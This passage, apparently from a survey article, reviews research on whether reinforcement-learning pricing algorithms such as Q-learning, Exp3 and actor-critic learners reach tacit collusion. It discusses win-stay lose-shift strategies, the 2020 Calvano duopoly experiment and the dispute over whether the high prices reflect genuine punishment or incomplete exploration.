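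Neither player defected alone in these 21 rounds, so neither learned that doing so yields 3.8. The same ignorance sustains apparent collusion among memoryless learners, but here the players would gain nothing from learning this payoff, because at g = 1.8 win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium for any discount factor above 0.125.

The proof gives a weaker guarantee when the players explore. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough, the players reach either win-stay lose-shift or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of rounds this takes is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The theorem counts lose-shift as cooperative, although players who follow it cooperate only every other round.

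Bertrand and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. Lower values of both made cooperation more likely. When the players took their lower-rated action in 20 percent of rounds (an exploration rate of 0.4 as defined above), no run reached cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to win-stay lose-shift no longer being an equilibrium at 20 percent. But the formula for these payoffs in their appendix implies that it remains an equilibrium up to about 25 percent, so random moves probably disrupt the learning before they remove the equilibrium.

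Programmers can't set a neural network's starting estimates directly, so in a further experiment a small network first played 500 rounds against a random opponent. That opponent cooperated half of the time, which made the network's estimates too optimistic for later play against a defector. The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell, and it moved from always defect to win-stay lose-shift within roughly 6,000 training steps.

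All of these results depend on self-play. Two firms would normally run separate programs with separate estimates, and among memoryless learners, letting such estimates drift apart was enough to end cooperation for many payoffs.

### Noise helps separate learners cooperate

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) gave each of two learners its own estimates and random starting values. The learners used a close relative of Q-learning, in which a learner values the next round by averaging its estimates over the actions it might take, including exploratory ones, instead of using the highest estimate.

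To find out what makes such learners cooperate, they compared learners with exact information to learners that rely on their own noisy experience.

| How the learners update | How often they reach win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|
| Exact information, immediate switch to the best reply | from at most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs |
| Exact information, small steps | from at most 40–50% of random starting estimates |
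| Noisy experience | in more than 80% of runs |

In the first row, each learner knows its rival's current strategy and immediately adopts the best reply. Even under the most favourable payoffs and settings, only 4 of the 256 strategy pairs lead to win-stay lose-shift. In the second row, the learners still know exactly what each action is worth on average but adjust their estimates gradually. They reached 40 to 50 percent only when the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1.

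Learners in the last row have only the information from the rounds they played. Their estimates sometimes change enough by chance to reverse the ranking of two actions, and a pair can then leave its current equilibrium. Over time, the share of runs in always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share in win-stay lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize, but don't prove, that noise dislodges learners from win-stay lose-shift less easily than from the other two.

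This complicates the idea that better learning removes apparent collusion but makes real collusion easier for agents to find. Win-stay lose-shift is real cooperation backed by a threat, yet the learners with exact information found it least often. They often missed it because always defecting is also an equilibrium, and a learner with exact information has no reason to leave it, whereas less accurate learners leave it by mistake.

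The mistakes take time to have this effect. Learners that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while learners that updated on averages from batches of a few thousand rounds needed about 100,000. Geng and colleagues derive that averaging shrinks the noise in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds in a batch. In their simulations, smaller batches made learners leave defection sooner, but Barfuss and Meylahn found no consistent effect of batch size.

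Exploration had a clearer effect. Agents cooperated little at a rate of 0.3 and took longer to cooperate at very low rates, so an intermediate rate worked best.

### Measuring time instead of endpoints

If exploration and learning continue at constant rates, a pair of learners never settles permanently. A firm has reason to keep its program exploring because demand and rivals change in real markets. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (July 2026 version), Janusz Meylahn and Maximilian Schäfer therefore ask what share of the time two separate Q-learners cooperate.

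They prove that if the learning rate is low enough, the learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each strategy is the best reply to something. Exploration can by chance produce any sequence of moves, so sooner or later a rival appears to follow a particular strategy for long enough that the learner adopts the best reply to it. The learners therefore never settle permanently on cooperation or defection.

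The theorem doesn't establish how long the learners spend in each pair, and it applies only to very slow learning. With the example payoffs, an exploration rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.65, the formula in the proof limits the learning rate to less than two millionths, while the simulations use rates of 0.1 to 0.2.

Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair also approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on the starting estimates. Their simulations support this, but they could not verify one condition that a proof would need.

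They use a heuristic to predict which strategy learners spend more time playing. A learner leaves its strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of its two estimates after some outcome, which should happen sooner if the gap between them is small. They therefore find the smallest gap in always defect and in win-stay lose-shift, and predict that the strategy whose smallest gap is larger dominates.

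In the example with an exploration rate of 0.1, a learner facing a constant defector meets defection in 95 percent of rounds and cooperation in the other 5 percent. Defecting earns the learner 0.1 more than cooperating when its opponent defects, and 0.2 more when its opponent cooperates. The gap in always defect is therefore 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.105.

In win-stay lose-shift, the gap in favour of cooperating is smallest when the two players' last actions matched. Each then expects the other to cooperate, so defecting earns 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.195 more in the current round. Defecting also leads to punishment in the next round, which would lower that round's payoff by 0.7 if there were no random moves. Random moves sometimes trigger punishment after cooperation or prevent it after defection, so the expected loss is only about 0.55. The gap is therefore about 0.55δ − 0.195, which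 equals 0.105 when δ is about 0.54.

In general, the critical discount factor for an exploration rate ε is

2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε) × [2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

The heuristic predicts that the learners cooperate most of the time above this value. The table applies the heuristic to the example and also gives the lower discount factor at which win-stay lose-shift becomes an equilibrium.

| Exploration rate | Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium above | Cooperation should dominate above |
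|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.96 |

Learners that remember one round can thus keep cooperating even if they never stop exploring, but the more they explore, the more patient they must be. In this example, no discount factor below 1 is high enough once the exploration rate exceeds about 0.31. Patience makes the punishment a deterrent here, whereas among memoryless learners patience mainly made errors last longer.

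Exploration also makes cooperation less profitable where it persists. When two learners always follow win-stay lose-shift, both cooperate in 82 percent of rounds at an exploration rate of 0.1 but in only 67 percent at 0.2, and their average payoff falls from 0.71 to 0.64.

The heuristic leaves out the learning rate and the size of the fluctuations, which can differ between strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore tested it in 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. They ran each combination from ten different starting points, for 200 million rounds per run.

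They scored the predictions with macro F1, which combines how many cases of each outcome a rule finds with how often it is right when it predicts that outcome. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The heuristic scored between 0.85 and 0.95 in the main tests, and moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score.

It was better at predicting the end of defection than the start of full cooperation. The score was about 0.95 for whether both learners defected in at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for whether both cooperated in at least half. Near the boundary, only one learner cooperated in many of the rounds. The two took turns cooperating about equally, so both still earned more than they would have from mutual defection.

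Some of the measured cooperation did not rely on a threat. Meylahn and Schäfer also count lose-shift and unconditional cooperation as cooperative, and learners used both mainly when the payoff from mutual cooperation was almost as high as the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. Neither strategy is an equilibrium of the dilemma. A learner that always cooperates can be exploited, so time spent playing that strategy is closer to seeming collusion. Learners almost never used grim trigger.

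These tests covered only exploration and learning rates of at least 0.1 and discount factors up to 0.85, because outside this range the starting estimates often still affected the learners after 200 million rounds. When both rates were 0.025, the score for predicting the dominant strategies fell to 0.82, and the rule found only 64 percent of the cases of one of the two outcomes. The standard pricing experiments use a discount factor of 0.95 and let exploration fade out, so their results can depend more on the starting estimates and early rounds than on which strategy is most stable.

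## The standard pricing duopoly and the dispute over its high prices

The modern debate about learning sellers began with a simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learners with one round of memory choose among fifteen prices. The pair usually ended up earning most of the monopoly profit. Economists still disagree about whether these sellers learned to punish undercutting or stopped exploring before they learned that undercutting is profitable. In this dispute, sellers are more sophisticated if they explore for longer and if their final strategies are better responses to each other.

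### The 2020 experiment

Both sellers face the logit demand introduced earlier, with a competitive price of about 1.473 and a monopoly price of about 1.925. Each chooses from fifteen prices between 1.43 and 1.97, spaced about 0.04 apart, and has a discount factor of 0.95. Each estimate starts at the long-run profit its price would earn against a rival that chooses at random, because both sellers choose at random at first. Exploration then fades at a speed set by β.

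Calvano and his co-authors combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of β, and ran each combination 1,000 times. A run ended when neither seller had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Runs lasted between 400,000 and several million rounds, depending on how long the sellers explored.

The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the whole range. It tended to be highest when the learning rate was low and exploration faded slowly, but it was lower when the learning rate was too low or exploration faded too slowly. The economists looked closely at one combination, a learning rate of 0.15 and a β of 0.000004, where the average profit gain was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. But when three sellers explored for longer and learned more gradually, it rose to almost 0.75.

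Sellers can earn high profits and still be making a mistake. To check for this, one can calculate the best reply to each seller's final strategy, which is known exactly, and compare it with what the other seller does. In about half of the runs, both sellers were playing a best reply at the prices they had settled on. Across all runs, a seller could have raised its long-run profit by only about 0.2 percent on average.

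That is very little compared with the profit a seller would forgo in an ordinary case of seeming collusion. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, a common result, and neither ever reacts to the other. Each earns about 0.322 per round, but either could cut its price to about 1.6 and earn 0.354 in every round from then on, about 10% more. Most sellers in the experiment had no such opportunity. Where both were playing best replies, the threat of retaliation must have made undercutting unprofitable.

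In the other half of the runs, a seller often missed its best reply by only one step of the price grid. But about 12 percent of all runs ended in price cycles of three or more rounds, in which the sellers almost never played best replies to each other. The profit gain in those runs was still 0.79. High prices therefore didn't require a well-learned strategy, though many sellers had one.

### The forced price cut

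To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues waited until both sellers had settled on a strategy, then forced one to undercut the other for a single round. The other seller kept following its learned strategy, and the first returned to its own in the next round.

The rival usually cut its price in response, to about 1.54 if both had been charging 1.78. The seller that had undercut it also charged a low price in that round, even though the rival's last price had been high. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they had returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds.

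In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced price cut lowered the long-run profit of the seller that made it. This is because, under the demand formula, undercutting from 1.78 earns only about 0.03 extra in one round. If both sellers charge 1.54 in the next round, each earns about 0.25 instead of 0.322, so that round alone loses the seller more than twice what it gained.

The sellers never learned grim trigger, a strategy under which a single random price experiment can end cooperation permanently. In 92 percent of runs, prices returned to their settled level from all 225 possible price pairs.

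In two control experiments, sellers competed more when they had no memory or were less patient. Sellers without memory earned little more than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. For sellers with memory, the profit gain fell smoothly as the discount factor fell, reaching 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. Rounding the competitive price up to the next step of the grid would account for 0.12 of this.

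### What happens when exploration changes

Critics accept that prices were high but attribute this to how the algorithms stopped exploring. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draw this conclusion from the battery simulations mentioned earlier. Their algorithms saw only past market prices and their own payoffs and couldn't directly observe rivals' actions, yet they quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin also found that a regulator could improve outcomes for society by intervening while the algorithms were still learning.

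Lambin's later paper, *Less than meets the eye*, develops the argument and attributes apparent collusion to sellers experimenting at the same time. This fits his market-entry simulations, described earlier, in which prices fell when only the newcomer was exploring. According to Meylahn and Schäfer's summary of this work in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, fading exploration drives the cooperation, and the apparent punishments may be artefacts of learning.

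*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the standard duopoly to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, so that every strategy can be identified. The result is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sellers charge the high price, each earns 0.338, and if both charge the low price, each earns 0.223. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and its rival earns 0.118.

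The possible equilibria are the three from the last section: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. While the sellers choose almost entirely at random, only always defect is an equilibrium, because a punishment can't deter anyone if the rival's next price is random anyway. With the decay schedule that den Boer and his co-authors chose, win-stay lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only after round 12,308, when the exploration rate has fallen to 0.29. In the simulations, hardly any pair of sellers played it before then.

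In the end, 41 percent of pairs played win-stay lose-shift, about 2 percent played grim trigger and about 4 percent played always defect. The other 53 percent settled on strategies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a good part of the high prices came from pairs without a full reward-punishment equilibrium.

This standard is stricter than the one used for the "about half" figure in the fifteen-price market. Den Boer and his co-authors require a best reply after every possible pair of prices, including pairs that never occur once the sellers have settled. Their 53 percent could therefore include threats that do deter undercutting. The fifteen-price sellers would also do badly by the stricter standard, since they very rarely played best replies after all 225 pairs of prices.

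The same simulations make it possible to test whether longer exploration removes these strategies. A seller makes about 1/β random picks in total, so the results for different values of β can be arranged as follows:

| Random picks per seller | Pairs ending in win-stay lose-shift or grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 55% |

These strategies become more common down the table and then level off. They should become rarer if they were only the result of too little exploration. Sellers need a long period of exploration to find a strategy that punishes undercutting.

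They may also need that exploration to end. When den Boer and colleagues kept the exploration rate constant at 0.1, far fewer pairs colluded. By Meylahn and Schäfer's stability heuristic, which compares the gaps between a learner's estimates, always defect should be more stable than win-stay lose-shift. With these payoffs, a discount factor of 0.95 and hardly any exploration, the smallest gap is about 0.105 in always defect and 0.08 in win-stay lose-shift, and more exploration increases defection's advantage. This discount factor is above the range in which Meylahn and Schäfer tested the heuristic, but the prediction fits the simulation.

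The critics are therefore right that fading exploration matters, at least with two prices. Their explanation, that exploration fades too soon, fits the evidence less well, because sellers that explored a hundred times longer were more likely to end up with a working punishment.

### Punishment or fallback price

A price cut that follows another price cut may look like a punishment without being part of an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues show this with a pair of strategies for the two-price market. Alice's and Bob's sellers each charge the low price only after a round in which Alice's seller alone charged it.

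Suppose both charge the high price and someone forces Alice's seller to undercut. In the next round both charge the low price, and in the round after that both return to the high one. The cut is unprofitable for Alice at any discount factor above 0.27, so this pair passes the test. But if Bob's seller undercuts, Alice's doesn't react, so Bob could undercut in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338.

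Forcing each seller in turn to undercut would expose this pair. So would calculating best replies, which Calvano and his co-authors also did. The example weakens the forced price cut as evidence on its own, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from runs in which both sellers played best replies.

The reason for the sellers' responses is less clear. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced price increases as well as cuts and found that price wars followed both. Some of their algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and then penalised any departure from them. A seller that used low prices to discourage undercutting would have no obvious reason to start a price war after a price increase, or to penalise departures from such a poor outcome.

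A calculation by den Boer and his co-authors suggests a simpler explanation. Against a rival that picks at random from the fifteen prices, the most profitable price is about 1.58, whatever happened in the last round. Sellers face roughly this situation for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Once they have settled, they see only one or a few pairs of prices, so their estimates for the other pairs still date largely from when the rival was experimenting. If something unusual then happens, such a seller falls back to a price near 1.58, which looks like a punishment next to a settled price of 1.78.

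A fallback price would explain why price increases also set off price wars, as well as several details that Calvano and colleagues count as signs of real punishment. The rival dropped its price to about 1.54 almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. After small cuts, both sellers went below the cut price. Across the different settings, the percentage by which the rival cut its price was strongly correlated with the profit gain, but a fixed fallback price would also produce this correlation, because the drop is larger when it starts from a higher price. Averaged over all runs, the learned strategies prescribe nearly the same, fairly competitive price after any pair of prices.

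But a fallback price deters undercutting just as well as a deliberate punishment. A seller that undercuts from 1.78 still faces a rival at about 1.54 in the next round, so undercutting is still unprofitable. By the definition used so far, this is a reward-punishment strategy, even if it arose as a by-product of random exploration. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour they found can occur in equilibrium.

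The origin of the punishment matters mainly because it affects how long the punishment would last. Punishment that arose as a by-product could disappear if the sellers kept learning about situations they rarely visit. For example, a seller that has been undercut might learn that a smaller price cut earns more than a drop to 1.54, and undercutting could then become profitable for its rival.

### Genuine or spurious

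*Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano and colleagues, 2023) mainly replies to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose memoryless learners ended up with high prices. It argues that those learners failed because they relied on high starting estimates to prompt exploration, whereas the sellers in the 2020 study experimented at random.

One simulation compared the two methods using two sellers of an identical product that costs 1 to make and that customers buy at any price up to 2. Sellers without memory settled on prices well above cost when they relied on high starting estimates. When they explored at random instead, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one price step higher. When sellers mixed the two methods, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

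The economists then gave the sellers a memory of one round and varied their patience. Sellers with high starting estimates still charged high prices when they cared almost only about the current round, so the threat of later punishment could not have sustained those prices. Sellers that explored at random competed when they were impatient, and earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when they were patient enough. When one of these patient sellers was forced to cut its price, the other punished it. This did not happen among sellers that relied on high starting estimates and had no memory or hardly any patience.

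Researchers can test any learning algorithm this way by removing either its memory, which makes punishment impossible, or the weight it puts on future profits, which makes punishment pointless. If prices stay high, the collusion is spurious. If they fall, and the unmodified sellers punish a forced price cut, the collusion is probably genuine.

The test is useful but not conclusive, because removing memory and lowering the discount factor both also make learning easier. A seller with fifteen prices has 3,375 estimates to learn with memory and only 15 without it, so removing memory gives each estimate 225 times as much evidence. Memoryless sellers might compete only because they have learned enough, while sellers with memory have not. Lowering the discount factor leaves the number of estimates unchanged but gives each new payoff more weight relative to old estimates. Among Xu and Zhao's memoryless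 learners, lowering the discount factor was enough to make errors disappear sooner.

The amount of exploration in the reply raises a similar doubt. Calvano and his co-authors give β as 0.0004, a hundred times its usual value in the 2020 experiment. Each seller then makes about 2,500 random picks, which is plenty for learning 15 estimates but averages less than one pick per estimate when there are 3,375. In their 2020 paper, they had treated four random visits per estimate as barely enough for decent learning.

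In one of the robustness checks from 2020, sellers with memory started from very high estimates and made no random experiments. They earned almost the full monopoly profit, more than in the main experiment. According to the reply, this method of exploration causes spurious collusion, so some of the extra profit may have come from mistakes, although these sellers were also patient enough for threats to work.

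The best-reply calculation from 2020 is better evidence than any of these comparisons because it measures the missed profit directly instead of inferring it from a different experiment. It supports genuine collusion in about half of the runs and shows only small mistakes in most of the others. The fallback explanation fits the response to price increases better, and it is compatible with genuine collusion.

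### Would a firm use such a program?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the result matters outside the simulation. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after round 165 contributes less than a thousandth of its total discounted profit. The sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so the profits from collusion add almost nothing to that total.

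In the first 165 rounds, the sellers choose prices at random almost every time. They earn about 0.28 per round, well above the competitive 0.223, only because most of the fifteen prices are above the competitive price. If the prices were spread evenly around the competitive one, random pricing would earn about 0.172. Making the sellers more patient doesn't solve the problem. In the two-price market, the share of pairs that learned to punish fell toward zero as the discount factor approached 1.

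A rival could also choose a better program. Den Boer and his co-authors let one seller use Exp3, a memoryless no-regret algorithm that makes a price more likely the better it has done. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the profit gains, now calculated from discounted profits over the whole period that matters to the firm, were as follows:

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
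| Seller uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seller uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whichever its rival uses, but two sellers with Exp3 earn less than two with Q-learning, so the choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. However, the calculation covers only about the first 85,000 rounds, and the Q-learner chooses at random in more than 70 percent of them. The table therefore shows that Q-learning reduces a seller's profits while it explores, but not that Exp3 could exploit a seller that has finished learning.

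These objections bear on whether a firm would want to use Q-learning. They matter less to customers, who eventually pay the high prices no matter how heavily the firm discounts its later profits. A firm might also train its program in advance. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination was specific to the old pair. The profit gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, without any random exploration. Den Boer and his co-authors reply that a program can't learn what actual customers will buy from training in advance.

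*Artificial Collusion* had narrowed its conclusion by the time it appeared in *Management Science* in 2026. It accepts that Q-learners can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that don't matter to the firm. It adds that both firms would have to adopt the same algorithm with the same settings and prices, and start it at the same moment, which "suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement". It concludes that it "remains to be seen" whether algorithms that collude without such an agreement are a threat.

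*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) gives more evidence that Q-learners learn to punish price cuts. Its market has only six prices, from 0 to 5, and sixty customers who buy from the cheapest seller as long as it charges no more than 4. The most successful Q-learners learned win-stay lose-shift. Werner also had people play the same game. Markets with two algorithms always had higher prices than markets with two people, and markets with one of each resembled the human ones. These results make it less likely that the 2020 result depends on one demand curve or price grid, but the learners were again two copies of the same algorithm.

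### What a better learner would do

In the 2020 experiment, longer exploration made best replies more common, and profits stayed as high or rose slightly. In the two-price market, longer exploration also made effective punishments more common. If the high prices were simply errors, sellers that explored for longer should have noticed the missed profit and undercut each other. For sellers that can remember the last round, the evidence therefore favours the view that this kind of better learning helps collusion.

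It does so only up to a point, because the sellers kept these strategies after they had stopped exploring. A learner that kept revising its estimates for rare situations could lose the fallback price that deters its rival, and with it the high prices, even if it made no mistakes at its usual prices. More learning could therefore first produce collusion and later undo it.

Longer exploration also doesn't change the kind of algorithm a Q-learner is, and Calvano and his co-authors didn't test any more advanced ones in 2020. Frick has since found effective punishments among much faster learners in the same market, but in only 36 percent of the cases tested. An algorithm that updates its estimates for neighbouring prices together would have fewer outdated estimates to rely on, so it would have to learn its punishments another way.

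## Simple against neural-network learners in a quantity-setting market

In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada and colleagues found that Q-learners cooperated less when they explored more, and that the apparent collusion disappeared with three algorithms the researchers consider more sophisticated. Sophistication in their work can therefore refer to either the amount of exploration or the type of algorithm.

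### How fading exploration can trap two learners

Before running simulations, they analysed two memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. They replaced the random updates with their averages, as Banchio and Mantegazza do, and assumed that at some point both learners rate cooperation above defection. With some further assumptions about the learning rates, they showed that the learners don't converge to cooperation if the exploration rate stays constant and learning goes on forever. They also showed that the learners never learn to defect if the exploration rate falls too fast.

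The pool game can illustrate the second result. Suppose g is 1.8, the learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor is zero, and both learners value cooperation at 3.6 and defection at 2. Each experiment with defection earns about 3.8 and moves the learner's estimate of defection a tenth of the way toward that figure, so defection overtakes cooperation after 21 experiments. Suppose also that a learner is exploring in 10 percent of rounds and that this rate falls in proportion to e^(−βt). If β is 0.004, the learner will defect by chance only about 12 more times, so it keeps cooperating forever. If β is 0.001, it will defect by chance about 50 more times, which is enough to learn that defection earns more.

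Even 50 experiments may not end the cooperation, because spontaneous coupling can bring both learners back to it. This fits Abada and colleagues' caveat that rapidly fading exploration is sufficient but not necessary for the trap.

Coupling also limits the first result, which describes how the learners behave after they converge. Coupled learners never converge, but they can still cooperate most of the time at a constant exploration rate, so constant exploration does not guarantee competition.

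The theory also doesn't explain why the learners first come to prefer cooperation. In the pool game, cooperating against a rival that chooses at random earns 2.7 on average, while defecting earns 2.9. Early exploration should therefore lead them to prefer defection, unless chance or their starting estimates favour cooperation.

### A market where firms choose quantities

In the simulations, firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge (Cournot competition). Demand is linear, so the market price falls by the same amount with each extra unit produced. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 12 minus total output. Two firms maximise their joint profit by making 3 units each, but in the Nash equilibrium they make 4 each.

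| | Rival makes 3 | Rival makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| Firm makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which firms cooperate by holding back output.

The simulated Q-learners remember the last period and observe the market price, so they could in principle punish a firm that expands. But mild punishments don't deter expansion in this example. If its rival makes 3 units, a firm earns most by making 4.5, which brings in 20.25, or 2.25 more than cooperating. One period at the Nash outcome then costs it only 2, so the rival would have to punish for longer or produce more than the Nash quantity (if both made 6 units, the price would be zero). In the two-price table used earlier, one round of competitive pricing was enough to deter a patient seller. Real collusion may therefore be harder to learn in a quantity-setting market than in the pricing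 duopoly.

Abada and his co-authors paired Q-learners against each other, with exploration rates that fell during learning to a final 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. The more thoroughly the Q-learners had explored, the less they cooperated afterwards. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner summarise this work as showing that Q-learners that explore enough don't collude.

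In the pricing duopoly, by contrast, longer exploration made working punishments more common. However, the two kinds of experiment changed different aspects of exploration. Suppose the exploration rate falls exponentially from 100 percent over a fixed number of rounds. If it ends at 0.1 percent, 14 percent of all choices are random, compared with 39 percent if it ends at 10 percent. The higher final rate makes exploration at the end a hundred times as frequent but less than triples the total amount.

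A learner that still explores in a tenth of all rounds has more chances to discover a profitable deviation, but it also punishes less reliably. Constant exploration at this rate greatly reduced collusion in the two-price market. The fall in cooperation would be expected if the Q-learners had cooperated by mistake, but also if exploration had disrupted real punishments.

### Three other algorithms

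A Q-learner estimates the value of each action, while the other three algorithms directly adjust their policy, the probabilities with which they take each action.

Exp3 is the memoryless algorithm that den Boer and his co-authors had already tested against Q-learning. It chooses actions with good past payoffs more often, after dividing each payoff by the probability it had of choosing that action. If that probability was 5 percent, it multiplies the payoff by twenty.

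Reinforce, which dates from 1992, has a memory in these simulations. It chooses actions according to its current probabilities, then makes those actions more likely in proportion to the payoffs that followed.

The actor-critic learner has two neural networks, one that chooses how much to produce and one that evaluates the results. Each has three layers, with 256 neurons in the middle one. The learner sets its own level of exploration, within limits set by a parameter that rewards varied choices.

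None of the three sustained the cooperation that Q-learners had reached. Some exploited the Q-learners' restraint when competing against them.

### The choice of algorithm as a game

Firms may not want a cooperative program if a better one can exploit it. Abada and his co-authors therefore study a game in which two managers each choose either Q-learning or a more sophisticated algorithm. One such algorithm, an actor-critic learner, consistently outperformed Q-learning, so they conclude that choosing Q-learning is not individually rational. Competition between the managers can then make the market competitive. The results were similar with Reinforce and Exp3.

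"Outperformed" could mean that the advanced program earned more than its simple rival, or more than a simple program would have earned in its place. Only the second gives an owner a reason to switch. In the quantity example, suppose two simple programs earn 18 each. If an advanced program earns 20 against a simple one, its owner gains by switching. But if it earns 17 while the simple program earns 15, it beats its rival and its owner still loses 1 by switching. Two simple programs could then remain an equilibrium. Abada and colleagues don't rule this out, since they also write that choosing simple programs is not the only possible equilibrium.

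They add that firms' choice of overly simple algorithms might itself be a sign of tacit collusion, since a firm would give up the profit from exploiting its rival only if it expected the rival to do the same. But a firm might also choose a simple program because it is cheap or easy to understand, and in some markets slow learning can be profitable even without an understanding between the firms.

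*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models such a market with two prices. Each program starts with some probability of charging the high price and lowers that probability in proportion to what it would currently gain by undercutting. All such programs end up charging the competitive price, but their owners choose how fast the programs learn and count the profits earned before they reach that price.

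Whether faster learning raises a seller's profit depends on whether undercutting gains more against a high-priced or a low-priced rival. In the paper's numerical example, each seller earns 8 if both charge the high price and −1 if both charge the low one. If only one undercuts, it earns 9 and its rival −3. Undercutting therefore gains 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one. A program that cuts its price quickly increases the rival's gain from doing the same, which makes the rival learn faster and ends the period of high prices sooner. If both programs start with a 90 percent probability of charging the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, the best learning rate in reply is about 0.91. When both owners choose their program's rate, they settle on about 0.48.

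The quantity example has the opposite pattern. Expanding gains a firm 2 against a restrained rival but only 1 against one that has already expanded. For games of this kind, the model implies that a firm always wants its program to learn faster. So the finding that simple programs are a poor choice may be easier to obtain in a quantity-setting market than in a pricing one. In the pricing model, each owner slows its program's learning for its own benefit, without any agreement, but only if a seller loses enough when its rival switches to the low price.

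### When owners can change only the settings

Conjeaud proves that competition through exploration rates never removes all of the extra profit. The proof depends on what a program that never explores can secure for its owner.

Suppose that in the pool game with g = 1.8, Alice's learner never explores and Bob's explores at a rate of 0.2. Bob's learner will eventually defect for long enough that Alice's switches to defection and never switches back. Bob's learner then learns to defect too, but it still cooperates by chance in 10 percent of rounds. Alice earns 2.18 on average and Bob earns 1.98.

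If neither learner explores, both may get stuck cooperating or defecting, depending on their random starting estimates. On average they again earn more than 2. An owner who earned 2 or less could therefore always earn more by turning exploration off, so no such outcome is an equilibrium.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because payoffs barely above 2 would satisfy it. Alice's payoff of 2.18 isn't a sign of collusion either, since it comes from Bob's random mistakes and Bob earns less than 2. The proof is also based only on long-run average profits, not on what the programs earn while they learn.

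Conjeaud also simulated the logit pricing duopoly with 40 possible exploration rates per seller. The game had two equilibria, one without exploration and one in which both sellers explored more than would have maximised their joint profit. Best replies mostly led toward the second. In a pool game with more players, equilibrium payoffs fell further, because each owner's extra exploration harms overall cooperation less and so reduces that owner's payoff less.

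In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) gave owners more control and counted every round. Their Q-learners remember the rival's last price and choose among seven prices, from 0 to 6, and the seller with the lower price serves the whole market. Owners choose the learning rate, the exploration rate and the discount factor from ten values each, so there are a million possible pairs of programs. The researchers simulated each pair 40 times, with 40,000 rounds per run.

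In the only equilibrium found, both owners chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. Prices were noisy, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level. The highest joint profits came from pairs of very different programs, usually with at least one that explored a lot.

Carissimo and his co-authors infer that prices stay high only if the owners coordinate their settings, which they call orchestration. They also conclude that letting exploration fade is not a best reply, but owners in their simulations could choose only constant exploration rates. The simulations therefore don't test fading exploration, the main feature of the 2020 pricing experiment.

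Conjeaud's results are fairly close to those of Carissimo and colleagues, although Conjeaud calls collusion unavoidable and they call it the result of orchestration. In both models, owners who compete through their settings choose a lot of exploration and lose some or most of the extra profit, but not all. Owners in both models must use Q-learning, and Conjeaud calls it a priority to find out how Q-learners perform against other types of algorithm.

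### Choosing among trained programs

A firm could also train its program beforehand and choose a version to deploy. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) examines this choice in the logit duopoly with fifteen prices. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang ran 500 training games, which produced 1,000 Q-learning policies. They sorted these policies by how well they cooperated with their training partner and how well they performed against an opponent that plays the best reply to them.

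Each owner chooses a group of policies and a learning rate, and receives a random policy from that group. Owners can also choose a program with random starting estimates. The programs then play against unfamiliar opponents for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

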